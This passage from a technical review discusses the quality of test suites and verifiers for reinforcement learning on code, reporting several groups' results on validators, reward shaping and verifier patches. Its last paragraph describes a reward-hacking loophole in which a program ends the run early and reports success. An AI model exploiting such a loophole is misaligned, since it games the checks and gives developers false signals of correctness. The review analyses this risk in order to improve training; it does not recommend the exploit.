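| CWM 32B | with more correctness tests | 55.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | original tests | 44.2 |
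| Qwen 2.5 7B | with more correctness tests | 42.6 |

HardTests and CodeContests+ both use more elaborate procedures to improve test quality than the direct method, but neither led to a better model in this comparison. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own version of HardTests and used fewer tests than CodeContests+ normally has, so both methods might do better in their original form.

Tests aimed at faulty programs raised the score by 2.4 points over CodeContests+. The headline gain of 3 points also includes a change to the reward, which gives 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the fraction passed. That change added 0.55 points with the new tests and 0.89 with the CodeContests+ tests. Better selection accounted for much of the rest. Choosing a more varied set of 40 existing tests, without writing new ones, raised the score from 65.41 to 66.91.

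The validator rejected about 30% of the generated tests, and a manual check found that about 10% of those it accepted were invalid. If invalid tests were spread randomly, only about 1.5% of the suites (0.9^40) would have none. The model learned anyway, so presumably the invalid tests cluster on certain problems or seldom reject the correct programs the model writes. Training without the validator lowered the score to 66.02 with the all-or-nothing reward and 67.21 with partial credit.

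Chambon and colleagues' runs lost 1.1 and 1.6 points, which is within the variation they estimate between repeated training runs. They also estimate that a test set of about 300 problems makes a score uncertain by about 4 points either way, though comparing two models on the same problems is more precise. The 2.4-point difference is therefore encouraging but not decisive. Zhang's MBPP experiment, which had far more tests per problem, also found a negligible gain.

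Xu and colleagues made a 7-billion-parameter model better at writing both code and tests without strengthening the reward for code. Only the dataset's own tests determined whether a program earned its reward, while the generated tests trained the model to write tests. It went from 28.6% to 37.0% on LiveCodeBench. Learning to write tests may have helped it reason about programs, but the tests it wrote could not have caught its errors during training.

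The generated tests helped the model choose among its own answers. On the TACO benchmark, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 5.6% of problems with one attempt and 5.8% when it used its own tests to pick from 16 attempts. After training, the same procedure raised its score from 12.3% to 20.5%. The trained model also wrote better candidates, so the tests don't account for all of the improvement. Adding lower-quality tests to a reliable suite made almost no difference. For the untrained 7-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench, picking from 32 attempts with the curated public tests gave 45.99%, and adding the model's own tests gave 46.15%.

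### Why the number of errors removed is a poor guide

In the leap-year example, the tests on 1900 and 2020 each remove one wrong program, but the 1900 test lowers p_H by 0.15 and the 2020 test by only 0.05. Training adds another difference, because some accepted errors become more common and others become rarer.

Li and colleagues tested this with two repairs to the verifier in their multiplication task. They first taught a small transformer two wrong answers to each of the 64 prompts, both of which the verifier accepted. One was a two-digit string that passed on every prompt, and the other was a string that passed only on that prompt.

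The first patch made the verifier reject the shared wrong string on every prompt, and the second made it reject each prompt's own wrong string. Each patch eliminated 64 pairs of a prompt and an accepted wrong answer and left 64, so an audit that counts errors would rate the patches as equal. Li and colleagues trained the same starting model ten times under each patched verifier.

| Learning rate | Advantage in correctness from removing the shared string | 95% interval |
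|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8 points | 4 to 13 |
| 0.003 | 38 points | 22 to 55 |

At the lower rate, which the selection rule would choose, correctness ended at 98.7% after the first patch and 90.9% after the second. The pass rate stayed at 97.3% or above under both patches at both rates, so a developer who had chosen the worse patch could not have told from the pass rate.

To measure how much of the gap comes from updates that carry over between prompts, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with separate parameters for each prompt. A 6-point gap remained, which they attribute to the starting model writing the two kinds of wrong answer with unequal probability. If the two effects add up, sharing parameters accounts for about 32 of the 38 points at the higher learning rate but only about 2 of the 8 at the lower rate, and the interval for that smaller estimate includes zero. The 38-point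 gap is the largest effect they saw and is not typical.

Their answers were two-digit strings, so a repeated mistake was the same string each time. In code, the nearest equivalent is a loophole in the test system, such as one that lets a program end the run early and report success. A developer could add hundreds of valid edge cases to individual problems without closing it, because the program exits before any of them run. Closing the loophole might fix only one known defect, but it would change the reward on every problem.
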